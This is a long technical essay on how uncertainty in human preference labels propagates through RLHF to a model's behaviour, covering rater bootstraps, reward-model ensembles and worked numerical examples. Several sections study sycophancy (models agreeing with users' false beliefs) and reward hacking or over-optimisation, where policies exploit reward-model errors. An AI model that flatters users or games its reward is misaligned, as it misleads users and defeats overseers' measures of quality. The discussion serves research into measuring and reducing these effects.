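When β is 0.05, the formula gives an impossible upper end of 138% for the range. It also uses 83% as the central value, but the average over repeated sets of labels is 73%. The average is lower because the value can fall further below 83% than it can rise above it. A Monte Carlo calculation avoids both problems and takes little compute here, since each trial only involves drawing a gap and converting it into a probability.

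At a β of 0.01, the formula greatly understates the uncertainty. It gives only 0.3 points because the curve is almost flat at the estimated gap. But the true gap has about a one-in-five chance of being negative, and a policy trained on a negative gap would probably choose B nearly every time.

A clear preference gives a stable policy even under fairly hard optimisation. When 70% of raters choose A, the reward gap is 0.85, and the whole 95% range for how often the policy gives A lies above 95%. However, the policy gives the other reply, which 30% of raters prefer, only about 1% of the time. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either reply, its choices match the raters' split only when β is 1.

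### From a rater's bias to a policy's habit

Shapira and colleagues apply the covariance to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. They trace this difference to the raters' preferences. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices and labels are unlimited, the difference equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction.

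Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 57% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, and 5% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 52% of the comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model gives correction the higher reward on average.

To see how common such a bias is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Although the measured gaps predicted the direction of this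 change, they may differ from the gaps among a policy's ordinary answers, because the scored answers came from models instructed to agree or to correct.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction, because a few answers with very high scores then matter more than the average. For best-of-n, Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in behaviour is

n · Cov₀(g, U^(n−1)),

where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. With n at 100, an answer at the median has a weight of 0.5⁹⁹, which is practically zero, so only errors near the top of the ranking affect what the system returns.

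They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts β log(m₁/m₀) from the score of each agreeing answer, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. The uncertainty of this correction depends on how reliably the developer can detect agreement.

### How selection turns variance into bias

The sensitivity formula also shows how quickly training drifts towards overrated answers. If g is the reward error d, the average error of the policy's answers rises by Var(d)/β. Under the ordinary law of propagation, an error with a mean of zero leaves the expected result unchanged, so the law omits this effect.

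The size of the bias in best-of-n follows from a simple model. Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Scores then have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12. As before, the highest of 16 lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, which is now 1.97 points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share of such a score that reflects true quality:

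Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)) = 1/1.25 = 0.8.

The chosen answer's true quality is therefore 1.58 on average, and the reward model overrates it by about 0.4.

| Answers to choose from | Score of the chosen answer | True quality | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same result for choosing among candidate changes to a model, where the effect is called the optimizer's curse. Accepting a change only if it appears to help adds another bias. Suppose the true effect of a change is −e, and the test has a standard uncertainty of e. The measurement error averages zero over all such tests, but 1.53e over those in which the change looks like an improvement. The same bias can arise when a developer trains several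 policies and releases the one with the best test result.

Selection also changes behaviour if the reward model is less certain about one kind of answer than another. Because exp(d/β) rises more for a positive error than it falls for an equal negative one, overrated answers gain more probability than underrated ones lose. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over a normally distributed error with variance s² has the same effect as adding s²/(2β) to the score. (Subtracting this amount instead is one way to penalise uncertain rewards.) Suppose half of a policy's answers are refusals, β is 0.2, and independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on refusals and 0.3 on full answers. With many answers of each kind, full answers gain a 0.20-point advantage and the refusal rate falls to 27%, even though both kinds have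 the same average score.

### The limits of the ideal policy

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who work at Apple, use their covariance identity to compare an ideal policy trained on the true reward r* with one trained on a flawed reward r. The loss in true reward from using r is

Cov₀(r*, w* − w),

where w* and w are the weights that the two rewards produce. The error enters through exp((r − r*)/β), so they describe the damage as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β. This describes the weights better than the loss, which cannot exceed the range of the true reward. If the true gap in the medical example is 0.080 and the labels give −0.020, the policy loses 0.010 points of reward with β at 0.2. However small β becomes, it can't lose more than 0.080.

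They also prove an upper bound on the loss:

loss ≤ C · (standard deviation of r*) · (root-mean-square difference between r and r*).

Both spreads are over the starting policy's answers. If all scores lie between −B and B, the constant C is at most exp(2B/β)/β. The bound implies that the loss goes to zero as the reward model becomes accurate, but it is too loose to use in an uncertainty budget. With B at 1 and β at 0.2, C can be as large as 110,000, while the loss cannot exceed 2. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt is harmless, but it also inflates the bound unless the developer first subtracts each prompt's average difference.

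The bound implies that if a developer trains n reward models independently and averages their scores, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all possible reward models. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The policy therefore approaches the best one available for that β if the reward models are correct on average, but it keeps any bias they share. Eisenstein and colleagues had observed shared biases persisting in practice and called this herding.

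In the best-of-16 example, averaging five reward models with independent errors would reduce the overrating from 0.39 to 0.09. If half of the error variance were common to all the models, averaging five would reduce it to 0.25, and no number of models could bring it below 0.21.

Their experiments concern another result, that the ideal policy's gain in reward equals β times the sum of two KL divergences, one in each direction between the starting and trained policies. This sets the highest gain possible at each distance from the starting policy. They estimated the limit from the starting model's answers alone, which usually took fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, though a small β needed more. (The paper's formula for this estimate appears to exchange the reward used for training and the one used for measurement, so anyone implementing it should follow the theorem.)

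The researchers tested a model with one billion parameters on summarising Reddit posts, and one with seven billion on responding safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-n came close to the limit, although it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt at the largest distances. PPO, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, which compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt) stayed well below it, despite an extensive search for good settings. The researchers didn't test over-optimisation or ensembles, but their results suggest that formulas for the ideal policy will describe best-of-n more accurately than policies trained with PPO, DPO or GRPO.

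### When true quality falls

In the table for best-of-n, true quality keeps rising with the number of answers, as it always does when errors are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues found that in practice it eventually falls. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs without noise. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised policies against the small models and scored the answers with the large one.

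Writing s for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the true reward followed two curves:

best-of-n: s(a − b·s)

reinforcement learning: s(a − b·log s).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, true reward peaks at s = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, which the reward model scores inaccurately. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Reward models of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

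In these experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance. It only made training stop earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, with new labels for each round, would add b·s·log k to the true reward. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which the researchers did not test.

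*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO also over-optimise, even though they have no explicit reward model, and that the curve for reinforcement learning fits them too when quality is measured by win rates judged by GPT-4. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that as n grows in best-of-n, true reward must follow one of four patterns: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. A decline after an initial rise is therefore not inevitable, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite the theorem as proof that it is.

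Large errors on rare answers are especially dangerous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, the reward model overrates that answer by 4 points, and all other answers have equal scores. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the bad answer's weight by exp(20), or about 485 million, and the ideal policy gives it 99.8% of the time. A developer who checked the reward model on 1,000 ordinary answers would almost certainly have missed the error.

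Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the number of labels affects over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Up to about log M, a larger K allows a larger gain. Beyond that, the labels contain too little information to guide further optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and the measured peaks followed this slow growth closely.

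The researchers then repeated the test with random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The curve still explained about 95% of the variation, compared with 97% to 99% without noise. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted the noisy results slightly better. In the theory, too, noise can lower the gain but not its rate of growth with M. The noise was independent from label to label, so neither result covers errors that all raters share. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so it remains open whether trained policies follow the same rule.

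### How real training departs from the ideal

Training algorithms only approximate the ideal policy, and their approximations can change how strongly an error in the reward affects behaviour.

The β a developer sets may not have its intended effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four common ways of including the KL penalty in training. Only one gives training steps that are correct on average. In another, the penalty contributes nothing on average, so training should behave as if there were no penalty. The version usually used in GRPO also fails to optimise the stated objective, though it trained stably in the paper's experiments. The experiments used mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show how much the choice matters with a learned reward. Some developers also adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near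 a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes. The final β then depends on the reward model's scores, including their errors, and the formula for a fixed β no longer applies.

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO also settles on a different policy from the ideal one, which is the starting policy multiplied by exp(r/β). Doubling every score has no effect, and in groups of two only the order of the scores matters.

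In the medical example, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap and leaves only its sign. With large groups, equal starting odds and β at 0.2, Vojnovic and Yun's version of the objective implies that the policy chooses the higher-scoring reply 99% of the time, whether the gap is 0.08 or 0.8. The estimate of 0.080 with an uncertainty of 0.100 corresponds to a 79% chance that A is really ahead. If repeated sets of labels varied in the same way around 0.080, about four in five of the resulting policies would almost always decline and the rest would almost always answer. The probability of declining would have a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points across policies, compared with 12 for the ideal policy. Real prompts have many possible answers, and the standard deviation depends on the spread of all their scores, so one uncertain gap would usually have a less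 extreme effect.

A developer can measure a training recipe's sensitivity to reward errors by adding a known error to the reward, such as 0.1 points for every refusal, and retraining with the same seeds. The formula predicts that the refusal rate will rise by about G(1 − G) × 0.1/β. If the measured change is quite different from this prediction, the developer should use the measured sensitivity in the budget.

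## What does resampling the raters reveal?

The most direct way to learn how much a policy depends on its raters would be to hire several new groups of people, train a policy on each group's labels and compare the results. Few developers could afford this, but the bootstrap imitates it with the labels they already have. It treats the existing raters as a small copy of the population they came from and draws new groups from them at random with replacement, so one person may appear in a new group three times and another not at all. The developer repeats the whole calculation for each group, and the standard deviation of the results estimates the standard uncertainty. The bootstrap requires only that the developer can repeat the calculation, without the linear reward or straight-line approximation that the formulas for reward and policy need.

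### Labels, pairs or people

Suppose five raters each compared 20 pairs of answers, and every pair contained a refusal and a full answer. The table shows how often each rater chose the refusal and how many times each appeared in three bootstrap draws.

| Rater | Refusals chosen, of 20 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
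| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Share choosing the refusal | 50% | 58% | 38% | 62% |

Over all possible draws of five raters, the share has a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. Drawing 100 single labels from the same data instead gives a standard deviation of only 5 points, because each draw contains about 20 labels from each person and so always has nearly the same mixture of tastes. Five newly hired people would bring a different mixture, so the larger figure is the realistic one.

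Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, calculated how large this error can become. Each label is treated there as the sum of an average, an effect of the rater, an effect of the item and a remainder, with variances σ²(rater), σ²(item) and σ²(rest). The mean of N labels then has the variance

[ν(rater) σ²(rater) + ν(item) σ²(item) + σ²(rest)]/N.

If a label is picked at random, ν(rater) is the average number of labels that came from the same person, including the one picked. ν(item) is the same average for items. Resampling single labels in effect sets both to 1. In a set of 100 million film ratings from Netflix, ν was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. For the roughly 40,000 labels from MultiPref's 227 raters, ν(rater) must be at least 176.

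A developer can also resample both raters and items, drawing each separately and keeping the labels that the drawn raters gave to the drawn items. Owen calls this the pigeonhole bootstrap, and others call it the crossed bootstrap. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), a draw includes one participant twice and one item three times, so each of their five joint observations appears six times, making 30 rows. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) proposes weighting each observation by the product of the two counts, which avoids copying rows.

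Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such data. Owen showed that the crossed version overestimates the variance, because it replaces ν(rater) and ν(item) with values larger by 2 and counts σ²(rest) three times. An example with 1,000 labels shows how much this matters. In it, 20 raters give 50 labels each, every pair has four labels, and the variances are 0.025 for raters, 0.05 for pairs and 0.175 for the rest.

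| What the bootstrap draws | Approximate standard deviation of the share choosing a refusal |
|---|---|
| Single labels | 1.6 points |
| Pairs with all their labels | 2.0 points |
| Raters with all their labels | 3.8 points |
| Raters and pairs | 4.6 points |
| Correct value | 4.0 points |

Subtracting twice the single-label bootstrap variance from the crossed bootstrap variance gives the correct value here. Owen mentions this correction, but it can produce a negative variance in small samples, and Owen suggests that a slightly wide result may be preferable.

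What to resample also depends on the measurand. If the developer would keep the same prompts when repeating the recipe, the resampling should vary only the raters. Drawing each rater with all their labels also redraws their careless clicks, so the resulting uncertainty includes both the choice of raters and their inconsistency. Adding a separate row for inconsistency to the uncertainty budget would count it twice.

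### Tracking raters in an evaluation

Ignoring who gave which label can make an evaluation look more conclusive than it is. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect on three datasets. DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. The Toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, and the same raters judged all 20 comments in a batch. D3code has 4,554 texts that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The researchers used three resampling schemes to suit these structures.

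| Scheme | What it draws | Tracks raters across items | Used on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and raters | Items, and one set of raters for all of them | Yes | DICES |
| Raters within items | Items, then separate raters for each | No | All three |
| Batches | Batches, items within them, and one set of raters per batch | Within a batch | Toxicity |

The researchers compared two simulated models. Model A's answers were real human labels from a fresh draw of raters, and model B's were similar labels with a fixed share changed at random. Model A is therefore better by construction, and the question is how many labels a test needs to detect the difference. They measured this with the p-value, roughly the probability of seeing a difference this large if the models were equally good. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

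With 30% of model B's labels changed and 5,000 labels from DICES, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers ignored who the raters were and 0.045 when they tracked them. On Toxicity, tracking the raters raised the number of labels needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and three other measures, and from 500 to 1,000 for three more. The true factor behind the fivefold increase could be anywhere between 2 and 10, because the researchers tried only certain totals, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500.

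On DICES, tracking raters mattered more when the differences between models were smaller. With 20% of the labels changed, 25,000 labels were enough for accuracy when the researchers ignored rater identities, but even 50,000 were not enough when they tracked them. The researchers did not track raters on D3code, so those results can't show the effect of tracking.

These results show how many labels it takes to tell two models apart in an evaluation, but not how much a policy would change if other people had labelled its training data. Still, the cause is the same in both cases: one person's tastes affect all of that person's labels.

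### More raters or more items?

A developer who can afford a fixed number of ratings has to choose between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated this choice in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, using distributions fitted to real datasets and treating the ratings as anonymous. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few to compare two models reliably. With the total fixed, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than collecting fewer ratings on more items.

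Pandita and colleagues found that the best number of raters per item depends on the measure. Measures that compare the whole distribution of opinions on an item need many raters, because two or three labels are too few to estimate a distribution well. On DICES and D3code, several of these measures reached significance with only 1,000 labels when each item had 40 to 100 raters. Accuracy, which uses only the most common label for each comment, worked best on Toxicity with one rater per comment. Tracking individual raters tended to raise the best number of raters per item. For the average error in the label distribution, it rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity.

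The DICES result arises partly because the same people judge every item in the simulation. Adding raters per item therefore also adds people to the study, and with one rater per item, a single person's taste would determine every label. Developers who collect training labels can increase the number of raters without collecting more labels per pair by giving each pair to one person and spreading the pairs over many people. As in the earlier example with 400 labels, this makes the reward gap less uncertain. Homan and colleagues also cite 2014 research by Lin and colleagues that supports labelling more items once each for training data.

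### Carrying the draws through to a policy

To apply the rater bootstrap to a policy's refusal rate, a developer would:

1. **Draw raters.** From a pool of 100 raters, draw 100 with replacement and record how often each person appears. On average, about 37 people will be missing from a draw.
2. **Reweight the labels.** Multiply the loss for each label by the number of times its rater appears. To vary the training pairs too, multiply this by the number of times a separate draw includes the pair.
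3. **Refit the reward model** with these weights, from the same starting model and with the same settings.
4. **Obtain the policy** by training against the new reward model with the same KL coefficient β. With DPO, the weights go directly into the policy's loss and step 3 drops out.
5. **Measure the behaviour** with the same test prompts and the same definition of a refusal.
6. **Repeat** with new draws and several seeds.

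Weighting raters is more practical than copying their labels because the data can stay in the same order for every draw, so the refits differ only in how much each rater counts. The developer shouldn't retune the settings for each draw unless tuning is part of the procedure whose uncertainty they want to measure.

### Separating raters from seeds

Each refit also adds its own random variation. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes between data variability, which comes from the particular training set, and procedural variability, which comes from the random seed. Procedural variability can be large. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) retrained reward models with identical settings and found that the new versions ordered 15% to 19% of answer pairs differently.

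If a developer trains one policy per rater draw, each with a new seed, the spread in refusal rates combines the effects of raters and seeds. To separate them, the developer can train a policy on every draw with each of the same few seeds, which makes 60 policies for 20 draws and 3 seeds. A single fixed seed isn't enough, because a small change in the labels can change the course of training even from the same starting point.

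The developer then averages the three refusal rates for each draw. These 20 averages vary because of the raters, but also because three runs are too few to average out all the chance variation in training. To estimate that variation, take each of the 60 results and remove its draw's average and its seed's average, both measured from the overall mean. What remains is the residual. Its variance, with 38 degrees of freedom (19 × 2), gives

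variance due to raters = variance of the 20 averages − (residual variance)/3.

If the averages have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the residuals have one of 2 points, the variance due to raters is 6.25 − 4/3, or about 4.9. The choice of raters therefore contributes a standard uncertainty of about 2.2 points. This estimate excludes any effect that a seed has on all 20 draws alike, since that effect shifts every average equally. It belongs in the rows for seeds, and estimating it well takes a separate set of runs on the original labels because three seeds are too few.

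Even 60 policies give only a rough estimate of the variance due to raters. The table shows the standard uncertainty of that estimate for three ways of dividing the runs, assuming normally distributed effects and a residual variance of 4.

| Division of 60 runs | True variance due to raters is 5 | True variance due to raters is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 draws, 2 seeds | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 20 draws, 3 seeds | 2.1 | 0.82 |
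| 12 draws, 5 seeds | 2.5 | 0.79 |

If raters contribute about as much variation as the residual, more draws of raters help more than additional seeds. If they contribute much less, additional seeds help slightly more, but the developer could hardly distinguish the effect of raters from zero either way, and the estimate may even be negative. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) studies the general problem of dividing a fixed number of runs between outer draws and inner repeats, where too few repeats bias the estimate and too few draws make it unstable.

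Researchers have used similar designs to separate other sources of random variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their pretraining seed. The researchers trained each copy five separate times to work out whom a pronoun refers to, then measured gender bias in the resulting models. The average bias varied between copies with a standard deviation of 0.11. When runs were grouped in fives regardless of copy, the standard deviation of the group averages was only 0.05, so most of the variation came from pretraining.

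*Poolwise* uses a crossed bootstrap with matched seeds. Its reward models select the best 30% of answers from a pool that covers many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared three training methods, using the same five seeds for each, where a seed is a pairing of initial weights and data order. They drew the test prompts and seeds with replacement 2,000 times, and used each draw for all three methods. If a seed favours all the methods, its effect cancels when they are compared. For models with 1.7 billion parameters, including each prompt's average rating in the training target raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4, with an interval from 0.072 to 0.160. This interval accounts for the choice of test prompts and seeds, but not the choice of raters, because the ratings stayed the same in every draw.

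### The price, and how to lower it

The rater bootstrap needs no new labels for training, but it can need a lot of computation. Suppose fitting a small reward model takes 8 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and training a policy takes 100. Sixty runs of both would take 6,480 GPU-hours, or about $13,000 at $2 an hour. For a large commercial model, 60 full training runs would be far too expensive, so a developer would have to use a smaller model or one of the following approximations.

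| Version | GPU-hours | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refit 60 reward models and retrain 60 policies | 6,480 | Nothing after the labels are collected |
| Refit 60 reward models and reweight sampled answers | 480, plus scoring | How real training departs from the ideal policy |
| Refit only the last layer and reweight answers | About 1, plus scoring | Also changes in the features |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | About 1, plus scoring | Also effects that are not a straight line |

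**Reweighting answers** avoids training new policies. The ideal policy reweights the starting policy's answers by exp(r/β), so a developer can draw those answers once, score them with each new reward model, and calculate the refusal rate as a weighted average. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) applies the same principle to simulations in general, reweighting results from one scenario to reuse them in others.

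The weights become very uneven under hard optimisation. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 answers to a prompt are equivalent to 368 equally weighted ones when β is 1, but to only 18 when β is 0.5. A better method is to train one policy on the original labels, sample from it, and weight each answer by exp(change in score/β). If the new reward models change the scores by only 0.3 on average, 1,000 answers are still equivalent to about 700 equally weighted ones when β is 0.5.

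Best-of-n also avoids policy training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares reward models by the quality of the answers they select, with five seeds for each. A developer could generate the answers once and have every refitted reward model choose among them. The variation in the selected answers would be exact for a system that uses best-of-n, but would only suggest how much a policy trained with PPO might vary.

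Refitting only the last layer turns the reward model into a logistic regression on fixed features. Each refit takes seconds, so thousands of resamples are practical. The loss has a single minimum, so the random seed doesn't affect the result if training converges. But the features still come from a model trained on the original raters' labels, or on no rater labels. If other raters would have led the network to learn different features, this method misses that variation.

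**The infinitesimal jackknife** requires no refits. It adds up each rater's squared influence on the result. For a linear reward, this is the sandwich formula, so it has the same weaknesses.

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) removes procedural variability with one additional training run, instead of many runs with different seeds. The second network is trained on artificial labels equal to what an untrained network would predict on average. Subtracting its corrected output from the first network's output removes the effect of the random start. The method relies on theory for very wide networks trained from random weights, so it is uncertain whether it would work for a reward model that starts from a pretrained language model.

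### What researchers have tried

No study seems to have resampled the raters, refitted the reward models and then retrained the policies, though several have done some of these steps.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, with three seeds. The reward models predicted the preferences of people in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of people in the held-out group with 69.6%. The gap of 2.8 points is small, given that the training labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But similar accuracy doesn't mean that the reward models gave similar scores or would have produced similar policies. Any two of the training sets also had three of their four groups in common, so the reward models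 would differ less than ones trained on separate groups of people.

Other researchers changed the raters without refitting anything. In one case study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) repeatedly drew groups of participants, used each group's ratings to choose among existing language models, and measured how well that choice suited various parts of the population. Large representative groups mostly led to better choices than small or restricted ones. When all the raters came from one demographic group, people outside it tended to fare worse. Raj kept the reward model fixed and drew PRISM raters with replacement 4,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of the 8.58% improvement from correcting their scale habits, which gave an interval from 7.59% to 9.42%.

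*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) comes closest to an end-to-end test, though it compared fixed demographic groups instead of random draws of raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts related to gender. They then trained seven base models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, which is about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between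 models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046.

All three differences were statistically significant, but the tests treat the seven base models as repeated measurements, and all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. If the women in the sample happened to be stricter than women in general, all seven models would reflect that. Resampling raters with replacement within each group and retraining would show how much of the difference could be due to which people happened to be recruited.

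### What redrawing the same people cannot show

With few raters, the bootstrap underestimates the spread. In the example with five raters, it gave 12.6 points, while the usual standard error estimate is 14.1. It can draw only 126 different groups of five, and it can't include an opinion that nobody in the sample holds. If 5% of a population objects to a certain kind of answer, a sample of 20 people has a 36% chance of containing none of them. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values began to resemble those of Toxicity, which has about five raters per comment. Small budgets may therefore have seemed sufficient for Toxicity because so few people judged each comment.

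Many datasets, such as HelpSteer2, also lack rater identifiers. A developer can still resample pairs with all their labels, but this gave 2.0 points in the earlier 1,000-label example, where the correct value was 4.0.

Resampling existing raters simulates hiring more people through the same channels. OpenAI's second group of labellers had not taken the screening test, but they came from the same suppliers as the first. Bootstrapping either group gives little evidence of how a policy would change if its raters came from elsewhere. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that developers choose raters in very different ways and often give only partial reasons, or none. Without knowing how a developer recruited the raters, an outsider can't tell which population the uncertainty estimate applies to.

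An error that all raters share appears in every draw, so it adds nothing to the spread. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers one possible source of such errors, working conditions that change how raters judge during a session. If long shifts make everyone favour short answers towards the end, every bootstrap policy will learn that preference. Hiring the same people to judge the finished policy would hide the problem further. OpenAI's researchers called this practice "perilous" in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), since it can show that a policy satisfies its raters but not that their judgements capture what matters.

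## What does the spread of an ensemble measure?

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same labels with different seeds. Developers combine the models' scores and treat the spread of those scores as a measure of uncertainty. This is far more common than resampling the raters, which developers seldom do. Because the models share the same labels, the spread shows how loosely those labels determine the reward, but not how the reward would change if other people had supplied the labels.

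In the medical example, 400 labels gave a reward gap of 0.080 between declining and answering in full. With enough training, every seed reaches this gap, so an ensemble would have no spread. But another 400 independent labels would typically move the gap by 0.100, and 400 labels from another 20 raters would move it by 0.170.

An ensemble's spread can also have little to do with the labels. Suppose the reward model has a second feature, whether an answer cites a source, and the two answers in every training pair have the same value for it. Training then never changes the weight on this feature, so each member keeps its random starting value. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so do the members' rewards for citing a source. Halving the starting values would halve this spread without any new data. Young proves a general version of this result for models that fit their training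 data exactly. The variance between members is α² times the squared length of the part of a new input that the training data left undetermined, where α is the scale of the starting weights. In experiments, the formula had a median error of 1.9%. A large spread therefore suggests that the labels leave something open, but its size depends partly on training settings.

### What differs between the members

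| Design | What differs between members | What all members share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seeds | Starting weights of the final layer, order of the data | Pretrained model, labels |
| Pretraining seeds | Starting weights of the whole network, sample of pretraining text | Labels |
| Resampled pairs | How much each labelled pair counts | Pretrained model, raters |
| Small heads | Starting weights of a few added layers | Features, labels |
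| Adapters | Small sets of added weights throughout the network | Pretrained weights, labels |
| Dropout | Parts of the network switched off during scoring | One training run, labels |

Of these designs, only resampling pairs varies the labels, and none replaces the raters. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) combined resampled pairs with new final layers. For each ensemble member, they gave every labelled pair a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability. These weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, almost the same as the counts in an ordinary bootstrap, so for a linear reward the spread would estimate the uncertainty from independent labels. Giving one weight to each rater instead of each pair would make the ensemble a rater bootstrap.

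### Similar accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size. The models' accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries and of assistant replies varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. But when the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, each chose the best of 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds agreed only 40% of the time, and two that shared a pretraining seed agreed 57% of the time. Models choosing at random would agree 6% of the time.

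Different choices matter little if the chosen answers are equally good, so the scores are also worth comparing. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, its score for that summary was 2.21 points above its average. Other models with the same pretraining seed scored the summary 1.96 points above their average, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it 1.68 points above theirs. These gains are 89% and 76% of the first model's gain, and both percentages are nearly the same when the choice is between only two summaries. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the percentages estimate the correlation between two models' scores for answers to the same prompt.

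This gives a rough division of the variance in one reward model's scores among a policy's answers:

| Part of the variance | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all 25 reward models | 76% | 81% |
| Pretraining seed | 13% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 11% | 11% |

The fine-tuning seed mattered less in the smallest summarisation models (220 million parameters), accounting for about 6%. In the largest summarisation models, an ensemble that varies only this seed would miss more than half of the seed variance. In the uncertainty budget's row for the reward-model seed, developers should therefore record which seeds they varied. Most developers start from a single public pretrained model. If they treat that model as part of the recipe, they can leave the pretraining seed out of their budget, but their result then holds only for that model.

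The reward models also disagreed more as training moved the policy away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries from the policy every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. A spread measured on the starting policy's answers can therefore underestimate the spread on the trained policy's answers.

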